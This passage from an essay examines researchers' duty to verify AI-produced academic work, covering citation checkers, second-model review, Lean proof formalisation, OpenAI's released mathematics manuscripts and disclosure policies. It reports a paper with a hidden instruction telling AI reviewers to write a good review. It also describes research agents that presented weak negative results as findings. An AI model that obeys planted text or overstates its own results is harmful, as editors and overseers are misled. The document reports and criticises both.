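Some philosophers replied to Pinillos that philosophy is like a conversation or a game, which AI would spoil. One compared using AI to looking up the answer to a word puzzle. Bloom, a psychologist, agrees that working things out is fun but thinks serious scholars sometimes have to give up that pleasure. In his view, nobody would respect a cancer researcher who enjoyed her work too much to improve it. He does accept other reasons against using AI, such as harm to workers or to our own cognitive powers, if those harms are real and large enough.

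Daniel Kodsi, editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, whom Inframethodology quotes at length, thinks it matters little who first produced a sentence. Writers have always depended on teachers, editors, dictionaries and stock phrases, and he regards AI as another such support. He judges writing first by whether it is true, useful or illuminating, and he applies this standard to academic work too, where "what matters is the research, not the researcher". A co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* similarly asks in Delo's *Strokovna revija* why an article should be rejected if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the journal's standards.

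These arguments are right about a lot. If the researchers her doctor relies on struggled with a dataset for months, a patient gains nothing from the struggle itself, and a rule that rewarded struggle would sometimes favour the worse paper. Where a text came from also matters much less when readers can test it themselves, for example by following a philosophical argument step by step or, in some fields, by verifying a result with software.

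But a literature review is hard to test this way. To find out whether version C is accurate, a reader would have to open the forty papers, which is the work a review is meant to save her.

Pinillos's example also combines the question of whether the journal should publish the cure with the question of whether the researcher did her duty. The journal should publish it, but she still failed in her duty by submitting it without checking. In practice, other people would test the drug before any patient took it, so everyone would be relying on them to do the checking she left out.

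Kodsi's comparison with editors and dictionaries assumes that the writer decides which suggestions to accept, and Bloom assumes that a human remains the author. Both give good reasons to use AI, even extensively, but neither gives a good reason to submit its work unread. Kyle van Oosterum makes this limit explicit. Weinberg (2026), in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, reports van Oosterum's principle that, other things equal, a writer may ask a language model to do whatever she may ask a human to do. She could have it transcribe interviews or object to her thesis, but she remains responsible for what she publishes. On that principle, submitting version C is about as acceptable as signing a human assistant's draft without reading it.

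### Passing on truths and understanding them

Hila distinguishes between reliably passing on truths and understanding why they are true. For example, a child can learn from a good textbook that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and will get the right answers. An older pupil may also know why the rule works. Since 10, 100 and 1,000 each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The older pupil can therefore work out that a similar rule holds for 9 but not for 7, whereas the child would have to look it up.

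Hila calls the older pupil's kind of knowledge reflective. It requires a true belief, access to the reasons for it, and an awareness that one reached it reliably. Hila argues that language models lack this kind of knowledge and only pass on truths whose basis people have already established. The second claim looks weaker than it did in 2024. A mathematician who works in AI wrote in the discussion of Kaufman's post that models can now produce new and significant results in mathematics.

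People who care mainly about results can accept the distinction and say that reliable transmission is usually enough. Hila agrees that nobody can understand the basis for everything they believe. Commuters cross a bridge without knowing structural engineering, and readers of version C likewise get forty accurate descriptions without knowing how they were produced.

Commuters are safe because engineers understand the standards and can revise them when the evidence changes, and this is the important point for Magnus's side. Hila therefore holds that people have a duty to understand the grounds for claims in their own field, or at least to evaluate how reliable their sources are. Someone who writes a literature review is in the engineer's position. In version C, the author did neither, and since she never read the review, she didn't even acquire the true beliefs. If she had read it and found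 it convincing, she might have had only an illusion of understanding.

Hila also worries that if many experts stop reasoning in their own fields, models may have less reliable material to learn from, because they depend on material that people have reasoned through. This prediction isn't based on data, and Hila concedes that a shortage of reliable knowledge could give people new reasons to think for themselves.

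### Decisions about people

People making a decision that affects someone may owe her their own consideration of her case. Human dignity is one reason, because she has her own reasons and circumstances, and someone should take them into account. This doesn't apply to version C, where nobody's case is being decided, but it does apply to some research and academic work.

Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) describes a doctoral student who came to believe that AI had written a referee report on a paper a journal had rejected. Even if every criticism in such a report were correct, the student could fairly complain that the referee hadn't judged the paper.

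Matthew Braham's experience with exam marking is a good reason not to push this too far. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's argument, he describes having Claude write model answers from his lecture scripts and mark 49 students' short answers to one ethics question. He concluded that Claude did better than he had, because he had missed things, tired of the handwriting, and marked elegant scripts more leniently than untidy ones. "So why would human error be preferable to silicon accuracy?" he asks. This is one teacher's assessment of his own marking, and he suggests combining human and AI marking, perhaps by checking a sample, rather than automating it completely.

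A human examiner who takes off half a point for a student's handwriting hasn't given her much consideration. For a short exam answer, she mainly needs an accurate mark and someone to appeal to, and a tested system with a human check could serve her better than a tired examiner. A university panel deciding whether to expel her for misconduct owes her more. It has to consider her account of what happened and be open to changing its mind because of it. If the members sign a model's recommendation without reading her statement, they have failed her even if expulsion was the right decision.

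## Can machine checking replace human checking?

If software checks research better than people do, insisting that a person check it too seems to waste effort. It may also do harm, because the person may "correct" things the software got right. On this view, the researcher in version C could have verified her literature review without reading it, by running the draft through good enough checking software.

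Stoyanov and Ilieva's rule could allow machine checking, because it requires a completed check under human control, and a person can control a check that a machine carries out. Whether such a check is enough depends on what it establishes, which differs greatly between citation checkers, AI reviewers and proof assistants.

### When people make the result worse

Suppose a tool reads 100 scans, 95 of them correctly, and a doctor overrules it on ten of the 100. If the tool was right about eight of those ten, the number of correct readings falls from 95 to 89.

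*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In one experiment, software alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and the two together with 69%. Combining the two tended to help when people alone were better than the software alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested much weaker systems than today's.

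A more recent trial in breast cancer screening also supports less human checking. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) compared this with a procedure in which an AI system scored each mammogram, and two radiologists read only the riskiest while one read the rest. The new procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% fewer readings. But at least one radiologist still read each mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that screening works as well with none.

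Overruling a system is also different from verifying its output. People judging hotel reviews had little to base their decisions on besides the text and a hunch. A researcher who opens a cited trial and finds that it enrolled no women has new evidence, so her correction improves the literature review even if the model is usually more accurate than she is.

### What a citation checker establishes

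A researcher can reasonably leave the search for fabricated references to a citation checker with a good record, because software is faster than a person and doesn't get bored. But the checker will approve a real trial of a sleeping pill cited as evidence about memory, even if the trial never measured memory.

It also checks only the references that an author included. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results by an internal version of the company's Astra model, which people had written up with the model's help. According to Scientific American, experts who read the nearly 250-page paper said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. OpenAI had initially claimed that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

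All of a paper's references could be genuine, and it could still fail to credit the people whose ideas it used. Missing attribution is one of the five risks in the Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians published in June 2026 and which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* summarises. Software could help by searching for similar work, but somebody would still have to judge whether the paper should credit it.

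### Asking a second model

A second language model can quickly compare a sentence with its source, but its approval means less than it seems to if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a model gets ten claims wrong in a long review. A checker that catches 80% of errors at random would leave two. But if seven of the errors come from a misconception that is common in the text both models learned from, the checker may accept all seven and catch two of the other three. Eight errors would remain, and the researcher would be more confident in the review than before the check.

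Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe a related failure in systems built from several models and tools. In semantic laundering, a poorly supported claim passes through a trusted channel and comes out with the status of a well-supported one, although the channel added nothing to its grounds. They write the grounds for a claim P as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

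Observations support a claim through inference rules that lead from them to the claim. A step strengthens the claim's warrant only if it adds an observation or a validated inference rule.

In their example, an agent queries a "risk expert" tool about a task. The tool is another language model, which returns "high risk", and the agent's software records the answer as an observation, as it would a database entry. Similarly, in a literature review, one model might write that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and a second model, which hasn't opened any studies either, might reply that the claim is well supported. This reply leaves O and I unchanged. If the second model had found a trial and quoted the relevant table, it would have added evidence that a researcher could examine.

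Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the problem comes from treating all tools alike, so better models can't solve it. They would let systems count database queries, sensor readings and calculations based on them as observations, but never a language model's output. Their position paper includes no experiments, and this rule seems too strict. The researcher who tested her abstract-sorting model on 300 known trials had evidence of its reliability, which is the kind of reason computational reliabilism requires. Their warning applies best to a reviewer model that nobody has tested on the task.

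Even an untested reviewer's objections can be useful because the researcher can check them, whereas simple approval gives her nothing to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents send their draft papers to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that human experts later found. Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, recommend using models to question a researcher's assumptions, but not as authorities.

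Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that Nick Brown, who investigates suspicious papers, found an instruction hidden in a paper's figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. It instructed any model reading the paper to give it "a balanced but ultimately good review". An editor who relied on a model's favourable report might have been relying on a review the author had dictated. The publisher retracted the paper.

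### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Mathematicians have a much stronger kind of machine check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, they write a statement and its proof as code, and a computer checks every step. Lean applies fixed rules, so by Romanchuk and Bondar's standard it does add grounds for the claim. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, barring a fault in Lean itself. But a person or another program has to translate the original claim into that formal statement, and Lean can't check whether the translation is right.

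A member of the Lean community found a simple example in a problem that OpenAI had used to demonstrate an earlier model. The problem is roughly as follows. Let f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, where a and b are different numbers, and suppose that f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = b − a for every x. Show that a + b = 0.

The proof takes a few lines:

f(g(x)) = a(bx + a) + b = abx + a² + b

g(f(x)) = b(ax + b) + a = abx + b² + a

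Subtracting gives a² − b² + b − a. This has to equal b − a, so a² = b². Since a and b are different, a = −b, and therefore a + b = 0.

A typing error in the formal version put f(x) = bx + a in place of g(x) = bx + a, which gave f two definitions. At x = 0, the first definition gives f(0) = b and the second gives f(0) = a, so a and b must be equal. But the problem also assumes that they are different. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a proof that a + b = 0 and also a proof that a + b = 7.

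A member of the team that published the problem replied that the proof was still valid for the statement as written, though that statement was much easier. Student contractors had translated the problems, so the mistake was human, and a person found it by reading the formal statement.

The same question has come up over a far more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and carries a million-dollar prize. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the result and another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the Lean code with the written paper and finds that the code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions.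 A lemma with stronger conditions covers fewer functions, so proving it doesn't establish the lemma in the paper.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, doesn't think it is likely to be fatal. He believes the Lean code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem may well be true, but mathematicians who study the written proof are learning an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

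Lean still saves people a lot of work. To trust a theorem, they only need to check that its formal statement and definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof, match the original claim. To trust the paper's explanation, they also need to know that it describes the proof Lean checked.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written largely by a model it hadn't released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

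OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says it found the problems in an internal audit, though some later reports credit outside experts.

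Lean had checked the main results of only some of the papers. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 300 formalised main results for the remaining 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. OpenAI openly said that the results were at different stages of verification and that some of the unformalised ones could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted stressed that it had not validated the results.

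Mathematicians have reacted very differently. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or correctable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, among those Lean hasn't checked. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

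In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says she asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The second model could be wrong too, so its answer doesn't show that the result is false. She would need to know which step it objected to and whether that step fails.

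Earlier experience suggests that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its proof is right. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that when the mathematicians tested AI systems on the problems, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI's own attempt did better, and the company thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct, though mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Models have improved a lot since then, so the error rates in October's manuscripts may be much lower, but nobody has measured them.

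### Did the warning meet the duty?

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because Stoyanov and Ilieva's rule covers only claims presented as warranted. A mathematician who posts an argument and says it may be wrong has misled nobody, and others may find useful ideas in it. If OpenAI had kept the manuscripts private until somebody had checked them all, it might have delayed correct results for years.

But OpenAI also announced "new mathematical results" that would push the frontier of human knowledge. In mathematics, a result is normally something the author claims to have proved. A company that calls the same file a result in its announcement and raw data in its repository is asking for credit for a proof it declines to vouch for.

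A general warning is also little help with any particular manuscript. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the 419 papers without a formalised main result, checking them all would take one person about sixteen years. OpenAI published before doing this work, and other mathematicians now have to decide whether to do it.

Even mathematicians who never read the papers may be harmed. Bañuelos (2026) points out in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that a young researcher can't tell whether to keep working on a problem that may already have a solution. If she stops and the proof turns out to be wrong, she has lost time for nothing. The mathematician Terence Tao compares knowing that a solution exists to being told how a film ends, because people no longer explore the problem in the same way.

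With this warning, OpenAI therefore met its duty to be honest about what it had checked, but it passed much of its duty to verify on to readers. That is epistemic abdication if OpenAI announced a manuscript as solving a famous problem without adequately checking it, but not if it offered the manuscript only as a possible proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell suggested announcing the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI could then have released the others as candidates and asked for help.

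OpenAI has since taken on some of the work. It keeps a public record of corrections, has promised more formalisations, plans to fund workshops and says it will withdraw papers it can't fix. But Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* notes that OpenAI didn't release the model's name or the prompts, although the advisory group had recommended both. Nobody outside the company can repeat the work without the model, so Sutherland thinks people should treat as unverified any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt.

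OpenAI is withholding the proof of a later result. On 26 October, it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. This puts expert checking before publication, as critics of the October release might have wanted. But OpenAI has already announced the claim, and mathematicians outside the committee can't check it. OpenAI could have avoided this by waiting for the committee before announcing the result.

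### Papers by AI agents

Kirgis and colleagues had experts check their agents' work before anyone could rely on it. They gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. The agents discarded hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as real findings. They also spent less than half of their budget for the model.

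The AI reviewers did reasonably well, because they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. So a paper can still be bad after a machine check finds a serious problem, if nobody with good judgement decides what to do about it. A researcher who ran the same checks and submitted the paper because it now mentioned its limitations would be making the same mistake as the agents.

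Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The authors also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues presented the papers as failures and released the reviews, so they didn't pass unchecked claims on to readers.

The AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, got a paper past human reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues report that its developers submitted three of its manuscripts for double-blind review at a 2025 machine-learning workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do beforehand, so nobody had to rely on it as part of the published record.

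Acceptance wouldn't have shown that the paper's claims were correct anyway. NeurIPS, for example, doesn't ask reviewers to verify every line, and when it had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The developers of an automated system can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones, though in this case they disclosed all three submissions.

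### What a person still has to do

Suppose the researcher in version C uses every check that suits a literature review. A citation checker confirms that all forty works exist. Another model, which she has tested on papers in her field, reliably detects sentences that misdescribe their sources. It flags three sentences in her review, and she corrects them. She has met much of her duty to verify the individual descriptions, and may have done it better than if she had read forty papers in a hurry. Requiring her to read all forty as well would mostly waste her time.

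She still has to find out whether the review left out important studies and whether its conclusion follows from the ones it includes. Machines can help with both, but she has to decide which questions to ask, and a clean report from the citation checker doesn't mean the checker looked for missing trials. She also needs permission to upload unpublished papers to any of these tools. She should tell readers which checks she ran, because "verified by AI" could mean anything from a title search to a Lean proof.

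No check gives her an understanding of the review or the ability to answer a critic. Constantin Kogler, a young mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study, shows how a person can supply both for a machine's proof. According to Bañuelos, Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. Kogler then saw that OpenAI had published a proof of the same conjecture. He posted his own paper four hours later and says it is much better. Machines found both proofs, but a reader who gets stuck on a step in Kogler's version can ask him to explain it.

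## What does it take to meet the responsibilities in practice?

Institutions mostly ask researchers to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure helps readers judge and repeat a study, but it doesn't show whether anybody checked the model's work. If version C's author adds the sentence "we verified all references", her readers only have one more claim to take on trust. Mirończuk points out that even a detailed statement only describes the safeguards the author claims to have used.

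### What disclosure rules have achieved

Very few authors disclose their use of AI. He and Bu (2025) collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of their fields, for *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. About 70% had a policy in January 2025, and nearly all of these required disclosure. But when He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023, they found only 76 (about 0.1%) that disclosed writing with AI. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, but by then about forty papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

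These figures don't show that 39 out of 40 such authors broke a rule. He and Bu's method can't distinguish polished text from generated text. They also searched only the methods sections and acknowledgements, but a few journals collect disclosures in the cover letter. Some policies may also have been too new to affect the papers. Still, two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, about what we would expect if the policies made no difference. That comparison is crude because some journals publish far more papers than others.

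Authors may keep quiet about using AI because disclosing it makes people trust them less. In *Judgements of research co-created by Generative AI*, Niszczota and Conway (2023) asked 402 Americans about a distinguished researcher who delegates part of a project and credits the help in the acknowledgements. About half read that he delegated to a PhD student, and the rest that he delegated to a language model such as ChatGPT. Those who read about the model thought the delegation less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less with future projects, and expected less accurate results. Each rating was about one point lower on a seven-point scale, with differences of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

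The participants were lay people, only 38% had ever used ChatGPT, and they did not know how the researcher had checked the output. Editors in 2026 might react differently. But if readers do react this way, a careful author who discloses using AI will lose trust, and a careless author can avoid that loss by not disclosing it.

Mirończuk suggests that a journal that wants a declaration about responsibility should ask authors to confirm that they followed the practices their field considers sound, not just list their tools. He admits that a dishonest author could sign this, but an honest author would at least have to think about how she had checked the work.

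### Matching the check to the task

Mirończuk also lists six kinds of work that researchers delegate, each with a suitable check and a question the researcher should be able to answer.

| Delegated work | What can go wrong | Check | Question for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and editing | The meaning shifts | Compare the two versions | Do I understand and accept the change in meaning? |
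| Searching the literature | Fabricated or missing sources | Check each citation against its source, and consult the primary evidence where the claim requires it | Do I know why this literature matters? |
| Programming and analysis | Faulty code or assumptions | Review the code, test it and compare it with reference data | Can I explain the procedure? |
| Interpretation | She adopts someone else's frame | Consider other interpretations | Can I defend this reading without appealing to the model? |
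| Choice of method | The method changes the results in a hidden way | Give a defensible reason for the choice | Why does this method suit my question? |
| Framing the project | The model takes over the research question | Reconstruct the assumptions herself | Is this still my question? |

A researcher can catch some of a model's mistakes by comparing its work with something she already has. Suppose she is studying whether night shifts make nurses more likely to quit. If the model edits her draft and changes "was associated with" to "led to", she can catch the change by comparing the two versions. If it writes code that counts retired nurses as having quit, she can catch the error by running the code on a few records where she knows the answer.

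The model's suggestion that burnout explains the result is harder to check, because she has to think of alternatives, such as that nurses on night shifts are younger and young nurses change jobs more often. The framing is even harder to check. If the model proposed studying nurses' "resilience", she may have started looking for the problem in the nurses instead of the shifts, and no test of the code or citations would reveal this.

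Some checks need very little expertise. In *Thinking Through Signs*, de Souza, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) asked three AI systems to condense three papers to a quarter of their length, then measured the results with an ordinary text-analysis program. Two of the systems typically cut the papers to about an eighth of their length without mentioning that they had missed the target. In one paper, words such as "responsible" appeared 17% as often as words such as "trust", but in one system's summary they appeared 60% as often. Someone who read only that summary might overestimate how much the paper was about responsibility.

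A word count can't show whether a summary is accurate, and a good summary may use words in different proportions from the original. The third system also had much more detailed instructions, so this wasn't a fair comparison of products. De Souza and colleagues present their set-up as a proof of concept. Still, counting words takes seconds, and a strange result is a reason to open the paper.

### Keeping a record

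Stoyanov and Ilieva propose that researchers keep an epistemic record of what AI contributed, what people inspected, recalculated and corrected, why they kept or abandoned each result, who took responsibility, and which systems they used. The AI system should write down its steps as it works, because an account written afterwards might give a plausible derivation that the system never followed. More important claims need fuller records. The proposal is conceptual, and Stoyanov and Ilieva have no data on whether such records help.

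The climate scientists Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) kept something similar while reviewing research on the heat that cities release from buildings, traffic and industry. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, they archived every prompt, model run and reviewer's decision so they could return to any earlier state of the project. When they noticed an early prompt was making the model classify papers too generously, they wrote a new version, reran the affected papers and compared the results.

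But they made their most consequential silent error themselves, by miscalculating a summary statistic. Nobody noticed for months, despite the team's good records. The records did help them trace and correct the error, so record-keeping seems more useful for repairing mistakes than for preventing them.

### Questioning the author

A researcher can have a model write her record, but it is harder to have one answer live questions for her. Mirończuk therefore suggests that authors answer questions live, without a model's help, about their evidence, assumptions, choice of method and limitations. An examiner might ask version C's author which of her forty studies she trusts least, and what would change if she removed it. She couldn't answer, though someone who had read the studies probably could.

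The examiner shouldn't expect her to reproduce every calculation or treat one bad answer as proof that she doesn't understand. Universities already question doctoral students this way at thesis defenses, and Mirończuk thinks they could also require students to explain their reasoning earlier in a project. A journal couldn't interview every author, but an editor could phone one whose claim a reviewer doubts.

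Live questioning is still untested as a way to assess or develop authorial warrant, and Mirończuk says it needs testing for fairness too. A nervous author, or one answering in her third language, may answer badly about work she understands well.

### Making one's own attempt first

A researcher can prepare for such questions by thinking about the problem before she asks a model. *Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026) tested this with 196 university students, who had to improve a product and later invent one. For the first task, some students worked alone, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and some had to come up with their own ideas before developing them with ChatGPT. Everyone worked alone on the second task.

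Students who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative improvements on the first task, but when they had to work alone on the second, they did no better than students who had never had it. They had mostly just told ChatGPT to generate solutions. Students who thought before using ChatGPT got no benefit on the first task but did best on the second.

The experiment measured creativity, so it doesn't show that people who think first find more errors or understand a literature better. It also suggests that thinking first has a drawback, because the results of the first task alone would favor using ChatGPT freely.

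Software can also interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI system's answer, for example by requiring users to commit to their own answer before they see the system's. Designers call such a step a cognitive forcing function. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when the task is a single decision. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

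A literature review involves hundreds of decisions, and a researcher may have no initial answer to commit to. She could still write down five studies she expects the model's draft to include and what she thinks they found. If the draft leaves out two of them, she can investigate why.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing functions on longer work, though without asking people to commit to an answer first. 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Doing both may be ineffective or even harmful. Users found the "what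 if" questions more helpful, both in the experiment and in separate interviews, so their opinions were a poor guide to what reduced overreliance.

### A delegation with stated conditions

One lesson Li and colleagues drew from their project is that researchers should delegate a task to an AI system only if the system can do it and the researchers understand the task well enough to judge both the output and how the system produced it.

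Screening papers met both conditions. The team had 3,035 records from a database search and needed the ones with real evidence about heat from cities. Claude Opus read each title and abstract, decided whether to include the paper, and gave a reason and a confidence level. It recommended 513 records. Two researchers independently reviewed the 262 least certain cases, and the team later examined the full texts of the papers that were kept.

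The rejections were riskier, because nobody would otherwise see a paper that the model had wrongly rejected. The team ran the model again on the 2,497 records it had rejected with medium or high confidence, which recovered 25 papers. They then took a random sample of the 2,343 records that the model had rejected twice.

The sample included 90 high-confidence rejections, none of them relevant, so the team accepted the other high-confidence rejections without reviewing them. It also included 60 medium-confidence rejections, and the team had doubts about nine. All nine turned out to be irrelevant, but the team considered nine doubtful cases too many, so it reviewed the rest of the medium-confidence group and found 12 more papers.

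So a sample of 60 contained no relevant papers, although there were 12 in the rest of the group. The result for the high-confidence group could mislead in the same way. Finding none in 90 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 4%. The team sampled this group less heavily than the other, so it must have contained more than 1,400 records, and 4% of 1,400 is 56 papers, which is a lot next to the final collection of 577. The true number is probably much lower, but the sample can't rule out one that high.

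Li and colleagues could accept this risk because they wanted to explain how the heat affects cities, not to compile a complete bibliography. If they had claimed that nobody had studied some question, 56 missing papers could have made the claim false.

Another task initially failed the second condition. The researchers asked the model to find papers about feedback, such as when a hotter city uses more air conditioning, which releases more heat. The model found many, but the researchers hadn't decided what counted as evidence of feedback, so they couldn't judge its answers. They later required a paper to report the strength of the feedback or give enough information to calculate it, and only 13 papers qualified.

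The researchers still had plenty to do after delegating. They recorded 959 decisions about information the model extracted from papers, and changed or rejected the information in 65% of them. Some of these changes came from the team's own evolving criteria, so 65% isn't the model's error rate. This is one team's account of one project, and the researchers say they don't know how well the approach would work elsewhere.

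### How much a spot check can show

The following numbers are only an illustration. A literature review has 40 references, and each has an independent 2% chance of being fabricated. The chance that at least one is fabricated is:

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

Now suppose that exactly one is fabricated and the author checks ten at random. She misses it if it is among the thirty she doesn't check:

30/40 = 75%

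She would have to check 38 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A spot check works much better when there are more fabricated references to find:

| Fabricated references among the 40 | Chance that ten random checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 4% |

She can therefore use a spot check to find out whether a review is full of fabricated references, but not to rule out that it has any. This matters because most of the affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit had only one or two fabricated references.

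If all ten references are real, she has learned little about the other thirty. Each still has a 2% chance of being fabricated, so the chance that at least one is fabricated is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. In practice, she wouldn't know the rate exactly, and ten real references would be slight evidence that it was below 2%. Errors may also cluster, for example in the part of the review on the most obscure topic, so she should look hardest there. But with only forty references, she should check them all, and software can at least look up the titles.

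Checking a sample of an AI's output is enough when a researcher knows the error rate and her conclusion would hold despite that many errors. For example, she might have a model sort 10,000 abstracts by whether they report a sample size, and find in a good test that it gets 1% wrong. If it classifies 60% of the abstracts as reporting one, the true figure is between about 59% and 61% even if all the mistakes go in the same direction, and hardly any conclusion would depend on that difference.

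The same 1% would be unacceptable in a table of drug doses, because a doctor looks up one dose and needs it to be right. References in a literature review are more like the doses. Each supports a particular sentence, and if that reference is wrong, a reader who relies on the sentence isn't helped by the other thirty-nine references being correct.

### What institutions owe

All of this takes time, which institutions have to provide. At fifteen minutes per paper, forty references take ten hours to check. If a university expects a model to save a researcher two weeks on a literature review, it should subtract those ten hours before giving her more work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that people may rely on a model's output without properly verifying it when a task demands more time and attention than they have. Clinicians who check AI-drafted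 notes seem to have similarly limited time and attention, and telling them to "check everything carefully" doesn't give them more of either.

The person who approves the work also needs some power over it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) argues that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and overrule the recommendation. Otherwise it may become a formality. A laboratory head who wants a researcher to approve a model's analysis should therefore let her delay the submission.

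Institutions should also train people to judge the work they delegate. Mirończuk wants universities to teach this as they teach statistics or research ethics, including which tasks students need to do themselves in order to learn. Lessons on using a chatbot are probably not enough. OpenAI describes an experiment in which students were taught causal reasoning, with no mention of AI, and reports that this training and access to ChatGPT had complementary benefits. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, but it makes sense that people who reason better would also use a model better.

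Finally, institutions could limit how much work they accept. The software company that He and colleagues studied had no such limit, and its output grew much faster than its number of reviewers. A laboratory with twenty hours a week for checking could limit itself to two literature reviews of forty papers each. This proposal is untested, and it would delay some good work. But without a limit, a researcher who checks her references will produce less than a colleague who doesn't, and may lose a promotion to him.
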